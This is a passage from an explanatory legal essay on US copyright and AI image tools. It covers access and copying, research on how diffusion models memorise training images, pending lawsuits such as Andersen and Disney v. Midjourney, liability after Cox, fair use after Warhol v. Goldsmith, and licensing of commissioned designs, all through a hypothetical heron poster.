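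Defendants sometimes show that they created a work independently even when the evidence suggests copying. In Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry v. Kalpakian (1971), the defendants had access to the plaintiff's jewelled bee pin, and their own pin obviously resembled it. The Ninth Circuit called this strong circumstantial evidence of copying, but it upheld the trial judge's finding that the defendants had designed their pin independently.

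Small oddities are often better evidence of copying than general resemblance. Suppose the designer mistakenly drew the reeds' shadows falling towards the sun. The mistake adds little to her protected expression, but if the same wrong shadows appear in version 3, few people would attribute them to chance.

Access means a reasonable opportunity to view or copy the work, and a bare possibility is not enough. According to the Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, a plaintiff cannot prove wide circulation just by showing that the work was on a website. In Woodland v. Hill (2025), a man who had posted photographs of himself on Instagram failed to show access because he could only speculate that the defendant, a musician, had come across them. The textile company in L.A. Printex v. Aeropostale (2012) had stronger evidence of access, because its fabric design had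 circulated widely in the Los Angeles fabric trade for four years while the defendants did business in that trade. A designer who shows her poster at the fairs where a rival buys stock is in a similar position.

The Ninth Circuit used to accept weaker similarity when evidence of access was strong. It abandoned that rule in the "Stairway to Heaven" case in 2020, partly because nearly everything is now available online. Even conclusive proof of access therefore does not reduce how much protected expression the designer must find in version 3.

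### Whether training counts as access

AI tools make the defence harder to apply because they can reproduce parts of a picture that the user has never seen. Suppose the rival never saw the heron poster, but the tool's developer downloaded it from the designer's website and trained the model on it. Unlike Hand's imaginary poet, who had no source for the poem except himself, the rival used a tool built partly from the poster.

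The designer can argue that training is access. Under the model jury instruction, she can show access through a chain of events involving a third party, such as a publisher who dealt with both sides. The jury can also consider whether "whoever created the work owned by the defendant" had access, and the developer plainly had it. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) describes training as partly exposing programs to large quantities of existing writings, photographs and paintings, which is close to the ordinary meaning of access. The rival's ignorance does not excuse him, because infringement requires no intent. A printer who reproduces a pirated picture in good faith still infringes. If ignorance were enough, anyone could avoid liability by having an AI model do the copying.

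The rival can reasonably answer that access means an opportunity to view or copy a particular work, and someone who types into a text box cannot browse the training data. Training sets also contain billions of pictures. If being in the training set counted as access, every image from the tool would meet half the test for copying each of them, and the access requirement would no longer screen out weak claims. Courts that refuse to infer access just because a work was posted on the open web have little reason to infer it because the work was one of billions in a training set.

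No US appeals court appears to have decided whether training a model on a work gives the model's user an opportunity to copy it. The better view is probably that training makes copying possible, and that its weight as evidence depends on whether the model can reproduce the work. If the model can reproduce the poster, the user had an opportunity to copy it, whether or not he knew it; otherwise, the poster's presence in the training set explains very little about version 3.

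Some lawyers compare the model to a human memory and rely on the doctrine of subconscious copying. In Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs (1976), a judge found that George Harrison had taken the melody of "My Sweet Lord" from the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine" without realising it, and held him liable. Plaintiffs often combine this theory with proof that a work was so widely known that the defendant must have come across it. The doctrine helps the designer against a rival who saw her poster two years ago, forgot seeing it and then typed a prompt that matched what he unconsciously remembered. But Harrison had heard the song, and the doctrine has never covered a person who had no contact with the work. Extending it to a model's training assumes the point in dispute, that the output came from the poster.

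### How often image models reproduce training pictures

A model has memorised a picture if someone can get a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it out of the model. Researchers call deliberate attempts to do this "extraction". *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a paper on how memorisation bears on copyright, points out that extraction can miss memorised pictures. A careless tester can also mistake a chance resemblance for memorisation.

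Two teams published the best-known early experiments in 2023, both on Stable Diffusion. Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in the training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in total. They looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly identical images, then compared those images with the training pictures. An automatic test with a strict pixel-distance limit confirmed 94 copies, and the team found 15 more by eye. The total of 109 is about 3 in every 10,000 of the pictures most likely to be memorised. When the team tried 10,000 unusual pictures, it extracted none from Stable Diffusion, though Google's Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 tested on it.

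Somepalli and colleagues used a looser definition of copying. They generated 9,000 images from ordinary captions and compared them with 12 million training pictures, using software that recognises copies even after cropping or a change of colour. About 1.9 per cent of the outputs scored above their threshold for a match. They searched under 1 per cent of the training data, so the true rate was probably higher. Many of the matches copied only part of a picture. For instance, captions with the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" often produced the same sofa.

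Later work has mostly examined why this happens and whether developers can prevent it. *Finding DoRI* (2025) took 500 prompts known to trigger memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated ten images from each, using a different seed every time. It counted a picture as memorised if at least one of the ten images scored above 0.7 for similarity to the original. It also tested NeMo, a method that switches off the parts of the network that seem to hold the memorised picture. After a single small adjustment to the numerical form of the prompt, the treated model again reproduced 73 per cent of the pictures. Suppressing a picture in this way may therefore not remove it from the model.

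*The Null Is the Hard Part* (October 2026) examined how closely Stable Diffusion reproduced 61 pictures it was known to have memorised. A strict pixel comparison found close matches for only 5 of them. When the comparison reduced each picture to five numbers, which keep little beyond the layout, 31 of the 61 had a near match among the outputs, against 11 in a control group. The overall count of matches was 42.9 for the memorised pictures and 13.1 for the controls, so memorisation does have an effect. But the count kept rising as the researchers generated more images, which a count of copied pictures would not do, and they concluded that most of the matches shared a layout without being copies.

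An output could differ from the heron poster at almost every pixel and still reproduce its arrangement, which is much of what the designer owns in it. Five numbers are too coarse to prove such copying, though, as the 11 matches in the control group show.

Duplication in the training data is the factor researchers mention most often. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors in predicting noise. A picture that occurs once among billions has almost no effect on the model. But when a picture occurs hundreds of times with the same caption, the adjustments add up until the caption alone can steer the denoising towards that picture. Most of the copies that Carlini and colleagues extracted came from pictures with at least 100 duplicates.

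An image model does not have enough storage to keep most of its training pictures. The file for an early version of Stable Diffusion was about 4 gigabytes, and its developers trained it on some 2 billion pictures. That leaves roughly two bytes per picture, which is too little to hold one. The model can still keep a few pictures in detail if they are repeated often in the training data. A popular poster that appears on hundreds of websites is therefore at far greater risk of being copied than one that appears only in a freelancer's online portfolio.

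*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that dataset size and model size also affect memorisation, and that fine-tuning carries a risk of it. Many users fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called a LoRA, on a few pictures. Memorisation increases with the add-on's capacity, known as its rank. A rival who trains a LoRA on twenty of the designer's posters makes copying much more likely than it would be with a general model, and because he chose the posters, he can't claim he didn't know them.

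All these measurements are limited because they come largely from early versions of Stable Diffusion, which researchers study because they know what the training data was. *Finding DoRI* says that comparable studies of other models were not yet possible. Nobody outside the companies knows how often the commercial image tools of late 2026 reproduce their training images.

### The US cases on image outputs

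Three California lawsuits may show how judges treat this evidence, but none has reached a judgment on whether a model or its outputs infringe copyright.

In the oldest of these cases, Andersen v. Stability AI, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023. The artists conceded in their first complaint that outputs were unlikely to closely match any particular training picture, and Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint. They revised their claims and added the AI company Runway as a defendant. They alleged that the dataset LAION-5B lists only web addresses, so anyone who trains on it must first download copies of the pictures (*Stability AI Copyright Lawsuit ruling*, 2024).

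Orrick allowed two further theories to proceed in August 2024. One is that the model itself is an infringing copy because it embodies the artists' works, and the other is that distributing the model amounts to distributing those works. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, both depend on whether the system contains the protected works in some form, so memorisation research is directly relevant. Orrick will return to the question at summary judgment, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen’s copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the hearing date.

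Disney v. Midjourney, which the studios filed in June 2025, centres on the tool's outputs. Disney, Universal and later Warner Bros. complain of pictures that show their characters. Characters are the easiest case for a plaintiff because they appear in many training pictures and are widely recognised. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* notes that outputs vary, so plaintiffs may have to prove each infringement separately.

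The studios will soon be able to check what Midjourney trained on. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), an order of 29 September requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures, videos and captions used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that the company left nothing out. Few freelance designers could afford a legal fight over this much evidence.

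Getty Images, which also sued in Britain, accuses Stability AI in a California suit of copying more than 12 million photographs to train its models. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson let most of the suit proceed in April. She dismissed only a claim about false copyright information under section 1202(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) lists a July 2027 hearing on motions that could end the case, with jury selection in January 2028.

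### Who answers for an infringing output

The rival who sells prints of version 3 is the obvious defendant. If the picture infringes, he is distributing infringing copies, regardless of whether he or the software counts as having made the first one. If he did not know and had no reason to suspect that he was infringing, a court may reduce statutory damages to as little as $200 per work, but it can still order him to stop.

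It is less certain whether the tool's maker also copies. In its 2008 decision on remote video recorders, the Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording, not the cable company that owned the machines. AI companies would like courts to see their users in the same way. In the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the studios reply that Midjourney cannot escape liability by blaming its subscribers for its own conduct. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a viewer picks the programme to be copied, whereas a user who types "heron among reeds" picks no existing picture. If the output reproduces the poster, the model and its training data supplied it.

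In a suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the image and video tool Hailuo AI, Disney and other studios allege that the tool's outputs often contain costumes, backgrounds and other details that were not in the prompt. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss the suit and accepted sample pictures that the studios' own lawyers had generated as plausible evidence that the tool readily infringes.

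A toolmaker that does not copy anything itself may still be liable for what its users do. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court sharply narrowed this liability in Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who shared music illegally. Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for it in two years, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. Lower courts had long held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court now requires intent, which a plaintiff can prove in only two ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The company must have induced the infringement, for instance by advertising its service for that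 purpose, or offered a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two thought the majority had limited secondary liability without good reason. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, adds that the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. The maker of a video recorder loses contact with it after the sale, while a service provider can learn that a particular customer infringes and decide whether to keep serving them. Most AI image tools are services in this sense.

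A general image tool has plenty of lawful uses, so after Cox a designer would usually have to prove inducement. A letter telling the maker that users keep producing her heron is probably not enough. The studios' claim against MiniMax survived because the company had allegedly advertised Hailuo AI with pictures of their characters. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a suit that relied instead on the argument that a product was tailored to infringement. In it, authors accuse NVIDIA of giving its customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. The judge considered the scripts separately from the larger toolkit and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. By that reasoning, someone who sells a LoRA solely for reproducing one designer's posters could be liable even though the maker of the underlying model is not.

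Frankfurt Kurnit also reports that, the week after Cox, a judge let a photographer continue his suit against Twitter, which had allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. The judge distinguished the Cox case because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's position that knowledge alone does not prove intent, so the ruling is not a reliable precedent for designers. In New York, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein refused in August to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory claims against Microsoft.

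In July, Midjourney relied on Cox to seek judgment on the studios' contributory claim, arguing that the studios allege no affirmative encouragement of infringement (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). The studios answered that their complaints contain many allegations about intent and that the motion does not address their vicarious liability claim (MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). The judge had not ruled by mid-October.

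Vicarious liability may be the more useful claim. It applies to a company that can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it, even if the company knew nothing, and the Supreme Court did not rule on it in Cox. The appeals court had cleared Cox on this ground because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A company that charges by the image earns money on each infringing one, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can block prompts and check outputs. It is debatable whether that profit is direct enough, since most customers pay for pictures that infringe nothing. The claim would be much weaker against a developer who releases a model for people to run on their own computers.

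### Records and tests

Suits like these take years, but a few files may decide a dispute between two designers. Some can prove copying, and others can support a denial.

| Evidence | Points to copying | Points to independent generation |
|---|---|---|
| Upload log | The account shows the designer's file as an input | The complete log shows text-only generation |
| Prompts | The user named the designer or described her composition | The user asked only for a general subject |
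| Seed and settings | A rerun fails to give the picture from the stated prompt | A rerun gives the same picture from text alone |
| Layered files | A layer contains the poster or a tracing of it | Dated sketches show the picture developing without the poster |
| Dates | The poster was online before training, or before the user's first prompt | The poster appeared after the new picture |
| Repeat generation | Near-copies of the poster keep coming back | The results vary and resemble the poster only by chance |

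A prompt that names the designer proves that the user knew of her work, which makes a denial of access hard to believe. It does not prove infringement by itself, because anyone may imitate a style. A prompt can also describe her composition. If the rival typed "heron left of centre, neck in an S, reeds slanting across the body, half a sun cut off by the right edge", he was probably looking at the poster, and it will not help him much that he didn't upload it.

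An expert can check a rival's claim of independent generation by rerunning the prompt with the same seed, settings and model version. A failed rerun is weaker evidence than a successful one, because companies change and withdraw models, and some tools do not reveal the seed. Layered files have also become less reliable evidence, now that software can split a finished picture into layers. Dated drafts that the designer sent to someone else are harder to fake.

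When no log exists, a court may have to rely on the surrounding facts. In the *Blade Runner* suit, Wu found the alleged upload plausible partly because Tesla already had the film still and Musk allegedly controlled the company that runs the image generator Grok.

In a repeat-generation test, an expert runs the rival's prompt many times with fresh noise and counts the outputs that come close to the poster. If each run has probability p of a close match, the chance of no match in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so 500 runs without a match make a rate above 0.6 per cent unlikely. The test also needs a control, such as a heron poster that the designer made after the model's release and so cannot have been in the training data. If the outputs come equally close to both posters, the likeness comes from the subject.

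The expert also needs to know how many pictures the rival discarded. A match that turns up on average once in 1,000 pictures has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once if the rival generates 1,000. That match would be a coincidence if he had never seen the poster, but if he had seen it and kept generating until something close enough appeared, he used the tool to copy it.

Failed attempts matter for the same reason when a copyright owner does the testing. Midjourney asked the court for every prompt and output the studios had used in preparing their complaint. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that Midjourney cannot obtain prompts whose outputs do not appear in the complaint. According to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026), Midjourney has since asked for a review of that June ruling, which also denied it information about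 the studios' own use of AI. The studios' examples may prove that the tool can produce infringing pictures, but nobody can calculate how often it does without the failed attempts.

### Version 3 under this analysis

If the rival's account shows only the short, general prompt and nothing suggests that he had seen the poster, he should win. Copyright does not protect the idea of a heron among reeds at sunset, and the poster's presence on the designer's website is not enough to prove access. Proof that the developer trained the model on her poster would help her only a little, because a picture that appears once on a freelancer's website is among the least likely to be memorised.

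The result changes if the details match. A heron with a bent neck is weak evidence of copying, but a half sun cut off by the right-hand edge, reeds at the same slant and the same two flat colours are together much harder to explain by chance. The designer could argue that the likeness is striking enough to prove copying without any evidence of access. She should first demand the prompts and the upload log, because an upload or a detailed description of her poster is a likelier explanation than memorisation. If the records show neither, repeated runs of the prompt could still show that the model had memorised the poster. In that case, the rival would probably be liable for the prints he sold even though he had never seen the poster. A claim against the tool's maker would be much harder to win, unless a court finds that the maker itself copied the poster or profited directly from the sale of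 the image.

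## Fair use, licences and commissioned work

Someone who copies protected expression from the heron poster may still have a defence if the copying was fair use or they had permission. The rival behind versions 1 and 2 never asked for permission, so he has to rely on fair use. Permission matters more when the person running the AI tool is a client who paid for the design.

### The four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act excuses the fair use of a work for purposes such as criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching and research. Judges must consider four factors:

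- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part is
- the effect on the work's value or on the potential market for it

Judges weigh the factors together, so a use can be fair even if one counts against it. In cases about pictures, most of the argument concerns purpose, particularly whether the use is "transformative". Judge Pierre Leval introduced that term in a 1990 law review article, and the Supreme Court adopted it four years later.

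### Campbell and Cariou

In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music (1994), the Supreme Court held that a parody can be fair use even if the parodist sells it. The rap group 2 Live Crew had released a mocking version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's owner refused them a licence. The Court asked whether the new work adds something "with a further purpose or different character". It reasoned that a parody has to imitate its target to make its point, while satire, which uses a work to mock something else, can work without borrowing and so needs some other reason to borrow. The Court also said that a refused request for permission does not count against fair use, so Tesla's failed request to Alcon would not by itself defeat that defence.

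In Cariou v. Prince (2013), the Second Circuit was more generous to artists who rework other people's images. Patrick Cariou had published a book of portraits of Rastafarians in Jamaica. The artist Richard Prince enlarged the pictures, painted over faces, pasted in guitars and sold the results through a leading gallery. He testified that he had not been trying to comment on Cariou's photographs, but the judges held that fair use did not require this. They found 25 of his 30 works to be fair use because their crude, jarring look differed so much from Cariou's calm portraits. They sent the other five back to the trial court because the changes were smaller, and the parties then settled.

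Under Cariou, the rival could have argued that an oil painting looks and feels different from a flat poster. But the court also relied on the fact that Prince and Cariou sold to different markets. Prince sold to wealthy collectors, while Cariou's book had earned him about $8,000. The rival and the designer sell to the same market, people who want a heron print for their wall.

### Warhol v. Goldsmith

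The leading case is now the Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), which concerned silkscreen portraits of the musician Prince. Lynn Goldsmith, a rock photographer, took a black-and-white studio portrait of him in 1981. Three years later, her agency licensed it to Vanity Fair as an artist's reference for $400 and a credit. The licence let the magazine print the resulting illustration twice in its November 1984 issue, once at full-page size and once at under a quarter of a page, and allowed no other use.

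Vanity Fair hired Andy Warhol, who made a purple silkscreen for the article. He usually sent a photograph to a professional printer with instructions to crop it and raise the contrast, which flattened the image. He then pushed ink through the screen onto canvas and painted the colours by hand. He made 15 more works from Goldsmith's photograph, and she did not learn of them until 2016.

After Prince died in 2016, Vanity Fair's parent company, Condé Nast, paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put Orange Prince, one of Warhol's portraits of him, on the cover of a commemorative magazine. Lynn Goldsmith, who took the photograph Warhol had worked from, received neither money nor credit. When she complained, the Foundation sued for a ruling that it had not infringed her copyright, and she counterclaimed for infringement. The trial judge found fair use, partly because Warhol had portrayed Prince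 as an icon rather than a vulnerable, uncomfortable person. The Second Circuit reversed, finding that all four fair use factors favoured Goldsmith.

The Foundation challenged only the ruling on purpose, and lost by seven votes to two. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, considered only the 2016 licence, because Goldsmith had dropped her other claims. She expressed no opinion on whether making, displaying or selling the silkscreens was lawful. She found that both pictures had substantially the same purpose in the context of the licence, as portraits of Prince that magazines used to illustrate stories about him. When the purposes match and the new use is commercial, the purpose factor is likely to weigh against the user unless there is some other justification for copying.

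The Foundation argued that Orange Prince had a new meaning because it showed how celebrity dehumanises people. Sotomayor accepted that meaning can help to show a distinct purpose, but said this message had no bearing on Goldsmith's photograph. She contrasted the portrait with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans. The soup company designed its label to sell soup, while Warhol used it to comment on consumerism and partly on the label itself. She said the analysis might change if the Foundation licensed a soup can painting to a soup company as its logo. Justice Neil Gorsuch added in a concurrence that showing the Prince portrait in a nonprofit museum might well be fair use.

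Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts. She complained that the majority treated Warhol as "an Instagram filter" and ignored the experts who had explained what he added. A magazine editor choosing between the photograph and the silkscreen would not toss a coin, she wrote, because the two look different and convey different things. She thought this new expression should count in Warhol's favour even though he sold his work. She also doubted that licences could solve the problem, since owners can ask too much or refuse. Sotomayor replied that if a buyer's preference for the new version were enough, every derivative work would qualify.

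Kagan's example shows that the pictures were not interchangeable, but Goldsmith could still lose business to the silkscreen. People magazine paid her $1,000 to use a photograph in its own Prince tribute, and undisputed evidence showed that photographers commonly license others to make stylised versions of their work.

### "Transformed" and "transformative"

The copyright owner controls derivative works, in which someone has "recast, transformed, or adapted" the original. In fair use, a use is "transformative" if it has a further purpose or a different character. Sotomayor held that a transformative use requires more transformation than a derivative work does, because otherwise the fair use exception would override the owner's right to control adaptations.

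A film version of a novel needs a licence even though it changes nearly everything about the novel's form. But a use can be transformative even if the picture is unchanged. A federal appeals court in Boston excused a newspaper that had printed unaltered photographs of a beauty queen, because the photographs had caused a controversy over her title and were themselves the news.

Kagan thought the market factor could protect novelists from unlicensed films. She also argued that the majority's test would favour the film-maker on the purpose factor, because he sells a different product to different buyers. Sotomayor denied that a new audience is enough, but her opinion leaves some doubt about how broadly judges should describe a purpose. "Decorating a wall" covers both the heron poster and version 2, but "decorating a wall in a modern style" covers only the poster. The Court warned against the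 narrower kind of description when it held that portraying Prince somewhat differently did not give the cover a sufficiently different purpose.

A new style alone is therefore a weak defence. The Second Circuit had said in the same case that a transformative use needs more than "the imposition of another artist's style" on the original, and the Supreme Court took the same approach. A user has to justify the copying with a reason other than "I can make it better". The rival in version 2 has done little more than impose a style on the poster. Kagan's dissent would not help him much either, since she objected to comparing Warhol with a filter, and the rival used a tool very similar to a filter.

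### Rulings since Warhol

Ochoa (2023), in *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use*, criticised the Warhol decision for unsettling the law, and Brooklyn Law School's *Prince, Warhol, and the Future of Fair Use* describes fears that artists who borrow images would face more lawsuits. The appeals courts have so far changed less than the critics expected. Authors Alliance's *A Comprehensive Review of Post-Warhol Appellate Decisions on the First Factor* (2026) counts twelve relevant rulings. Judges found the use both transformative and fair in six, and ruled against the user in all five cases where they found it not transformative. In the remaining case, they found fair use without discussing transformation.

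That correlation does not prove that the label determines outcomes, because judges who have already concluded that a use is fair have good reason to call it transformative. The twelve also include a 2024 opinion that the Tenth Circuit later vacated, which held that the series *Tiger King* needed to comment on the funeral footage it used. The court has since ruled for Netflix on the 66-second clip, according to Law360's *Netflix Urges 10th Circ. To Leave 'Tiger King' Ruling Intact*, and the other side has asked for a rehearing.

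The New York rulings of 2025 on photographs are closer to the heron poster. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) describes Romanova v. Amilus, in which a website put a photographer's portrait of a woman with pet snakes into an article about pet trends. The trial judge found fair use on her own initiative, although the website had not defended the suit. The Second Circuit reversed because nothing justified the copying. To justify it, a website would probably have to comment on the photograph or the photographer, and stating a fact about the picture is not enough.

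In Monroe v. NorthStar Source Group, an Instagram account cropped the watermark off 11 photographs of 1990s hip-hop and R&B artists and posted them with hashtags such as #throwback. The account's owner said this "recontextualized" the photographs. The judge found that the posts displayed images of famous musicians just as the originals did, and that they harmed a market in which the photographer regularly sold licences. By the same reasoning, a caption calling the crimson heron a "reimagining" would not help the rival.

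In January 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the jury's finding of fair use for four social media posts in which Sedlik's photograph was visible while the tattoo artist Kat Von D worked. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict* reports that the panel found the posts had a different purpose from the photograph and were likely to have little effect on its market. The panel issued this ruling separately from its opinion on the tattoo's similarity to the photograph. Murguia's June order vacated "the three-judge panel opinion", in the singular, so it is unclear whether the fair use ruling still stands.

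*The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) explains that in 2025 two California judges held training language models on books to be fair use. The developer's defence for training does not extend to a user who sells a reworked poster, because selling is a different act.

### A rival's prints and a magazine's critique

If the rival sells versions 1 and 2 as prints, each factor favours the designer. His prints serve the same purpose as hers, and he does not use the crimson sky or the brushstrokes to comment on the poster. The poster is a creative work, which copyright protects more strongly than a factual one. Version 1 takes the whole drawing, and version 2 takes the composition and nearly all the contours, although the rival could have drawn his own heron.

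The market factor weighs just as heavily against him. Some buyers will choose the pink-and-crimson heron over the blue one, and the designer also loses the chance to license other colourways or a painted edition. Courts consider what would happen if many people did the same thing, which matters more now that recolouring a design takes about four seconds.

The result changes if a design magazine makes the same two pictures to criticise the poster. Suppose it prints version 1 beside the original to argue that the poster owes its calm entirely to the slate blue, and version 2 in a drawn gilt frame to mock the poster's austerity. Readers can see that both pictures target the poster. The magazine earns money from the article, but that counts for less when the purpose is so different.

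The creative nature of the poster still favours the designer, though the Supreme Court gave this little weight in Campbell because parodists nearly always copy creative works. The magazine has to reproduce the whole drawing to show what the colour does, but it can do so at a small size. In Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley (2006), the Second Circuit found it fair for a book on the Grateful Dead to reproduce concert posters this way. The parody needs only enough of the poster for readers to recognise it, so the designer could argue that copying every reed was excessive.

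Few people would buy the magazine instead of a print of the poster. The market factor concerns sales lost to a substitute, so it excludes any sales the designer loses because the article's criticism persuades readers that the poster is dull.

The article would not excuse every later use the magazine made of the files. If the magazine sold the oil-painted heron as a full-size print, without the frame or the joke, a judge would assess that sale separately and probably treat it like the rival's. The rival cannot excuse his own prints by calling them a parody after the designer complains, because courts consider what a viewer could reasonably perceive, not what the user says he meant.

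### Who owns a commissioned design

The designer made the heron poster on her own account. If a nature reserve had commissioned it, paying her fee would not by itself have given the reserve the copyright. Owning the original drawing would not have done so either, because the object and the copyright are separate property under the Act.

The reserve would count as the legal author if the poster was a work made for hire, a category that covers what employees create as part of their jobs. In Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid (1989), a dispute over a sculpture, the Supreme Court applied the ordinary legal tests of employment, including who controls the work, who supplies the tools and whether the hiring party pays benefits. A freelancer who works in her own studio for a fixed fee is usually not an employee.

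A commissioned work can also be a work made for hire, but only if both sides sign a written agreement saying so and the work falls into one of nine categories in the Act. A magazine illustration can qualify as a contribution to a collective work, and a picture that accompanies a book's text can qualify as a supplementary work. A stand-alone poster fits none of the nine categories, so it is not a work made for hire even if the contract calls it one.

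Many contracts therefore add an assignment, which transfers the copyright and requires the designer's signature. The reserve could then have AI rework the poster in any way the contract did not restrict, and the designer would need its permission to make version 4. She could generally end the assignment after 35 years, a right she would not have if the poster were a work made for hire.

A licence permits certain uses of a design while the designer keeps the copyright. An exclusive licence must be in writing, but a non-exclusive one can be oral or implied by conduct. The permission can be narrow, as in Goldsmith's licence to Vanity Fair, and a client's contractor can easily exceed it, as Warhol did with his 15 other works.

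### Whether a client may have AI rework the design

When a licence does not mention alterations, a court has to infer what the parties intended. In Effects Associates v. Cohen (1990), a film-maker used special-effects footage in a horror film without a written licence. The Ninth Circuit found an implied licence because the effects company had made the footage at his request and handed it over for use in the film. In Asset Marketing Systems v. Gagnon (2008), the same court held that a client could keep using and modifying custom software after it stopped working with the programmer. That ruling may not extend to a finished poster, which does not need maintenance as software does.

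The Second Circuit took a stricter view of editing in Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies (1976). The network had cut 24 minutes from 90 minutes of Monty Python programmes, although the group's contract with the BBC allowed only limited changes to its scripts. The court held that permission to broadcast the programmes probably did not cover such heavy cuts.

For an AI edit, the kind of change should matter more than the software. If the reserve commissioned the poster for an advertising campaign, a court would probably infer permission to resize it or extend the sky to fit a bus shelter. Permission for a crimson version for a second campaign is more doubtful. It could depend on the fee, trade custom, what the parties discussed and whether the designer supplied layered files, which suggest that she expected edits. Fine-tuning a model on her work to produce the next ten posters would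 almost certainly exceed that permission, because it would replace commissions she might have received.

A client with a non-exclusive licence generally cannot pass its rights on without the copyright owner's consent, yet many image tools require users to grant the provider a licence to whatever they upload. The reserve might therefore be free to edit the poster but not to upload it to such a tool.

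### Contract clauses on AI editing

Trade bodies, including the Graphic Artists Guild in the United States and the Association of Illustrators in Britain, have encouraged their members to address AI in their contracts. Much of this advice concerns training. A designer who also wants to prevent versions 1 and 2 needs a clause on editing, because a client can rework a picture without training a model on it.

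A workable clause licenses the artwork as delivered and bars the client from uploading it to generative software, or altering it with such software, without the designer's written consent. It deals with training and fine-tuning separately. It should allow routine work such as cropping and retouching, because ordinary photo editors now include generative functions and a client could otherwise break the contract by removing a speck of dust.

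The wording also affects what the designer can recover. If the clause limits the scope of the licence, a client who goes beyond it infringes her copyright, and she may be able to claim statutory damages. If the client merely promises not to use AI, the designer may have only a claim for breach of contract and would have to prove her loss.

Clients also have reasons to ask for AI clauses. A client that pays for an assignment of copyright expects to be able to stop competitors from using the design. If the designer generated the design from a prompt, she may have no copyright to assign, so the client may want her either to promise that she drew it or to identify the parts she generated.

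### What image tools' terms can and cannot grant

Under OpenAI's terms in 2025, users kept any rights they had in their uploads and owned the output as between themselves and the company. OpenAI assigned them its interest in the output, "if any". Users had to confirm that they held the rights needed for what they uploaded. OpenAI could train its models on material from consumer accounts unless the user opted out, but excluded business accounts by default.

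Midjourney's terms of the same period gave users ownership of their images as far as the law allowed, with exceptions. For example, a company with more than $1 million in yearly revenue needed one of the more expensive subscriptions to own its images. Users gave Midjourney a permanent licence to reproduce and adapt their prompts, uploads and results. Images were public by default, and other users could rework them. Adobe promised not to train its Firefly image models on customers' files, except those they submitted to its stock library.

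OpenAI's words "if any" matter because a company cannot assign a right that does not exist or create a copyright by contract. A company whose terms state that the rival "owns" version 3 is mainly promising not to claim the picture for itself. Someone who copies version 3 from the rival's shop window never agreed to those terms and is not bound by them. The rival has a copyright to enforce only if he contributed enough expression of his own.

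The terms cannot take away the designer's rights either. She never agreed to the rival's upload, so it gives neither him nor the toolmaker any right in her drawing. If he wrongly confirmed that he had the necessary rights, he has also broken his contract with the toolmaker.

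## Whether writing prompts makes someone an author

The rival in version 3 typed a request for a poster of a heron among reeds at sunset and now sells the result. If another shop copies the picture, he can object only if he is its author. US courts have dealt with pictures made by machines since the 1880s, but they have not yet ruled on whether describing a picture to a machine makes someone its author.

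### From Sarony's camera to Thaler's machine

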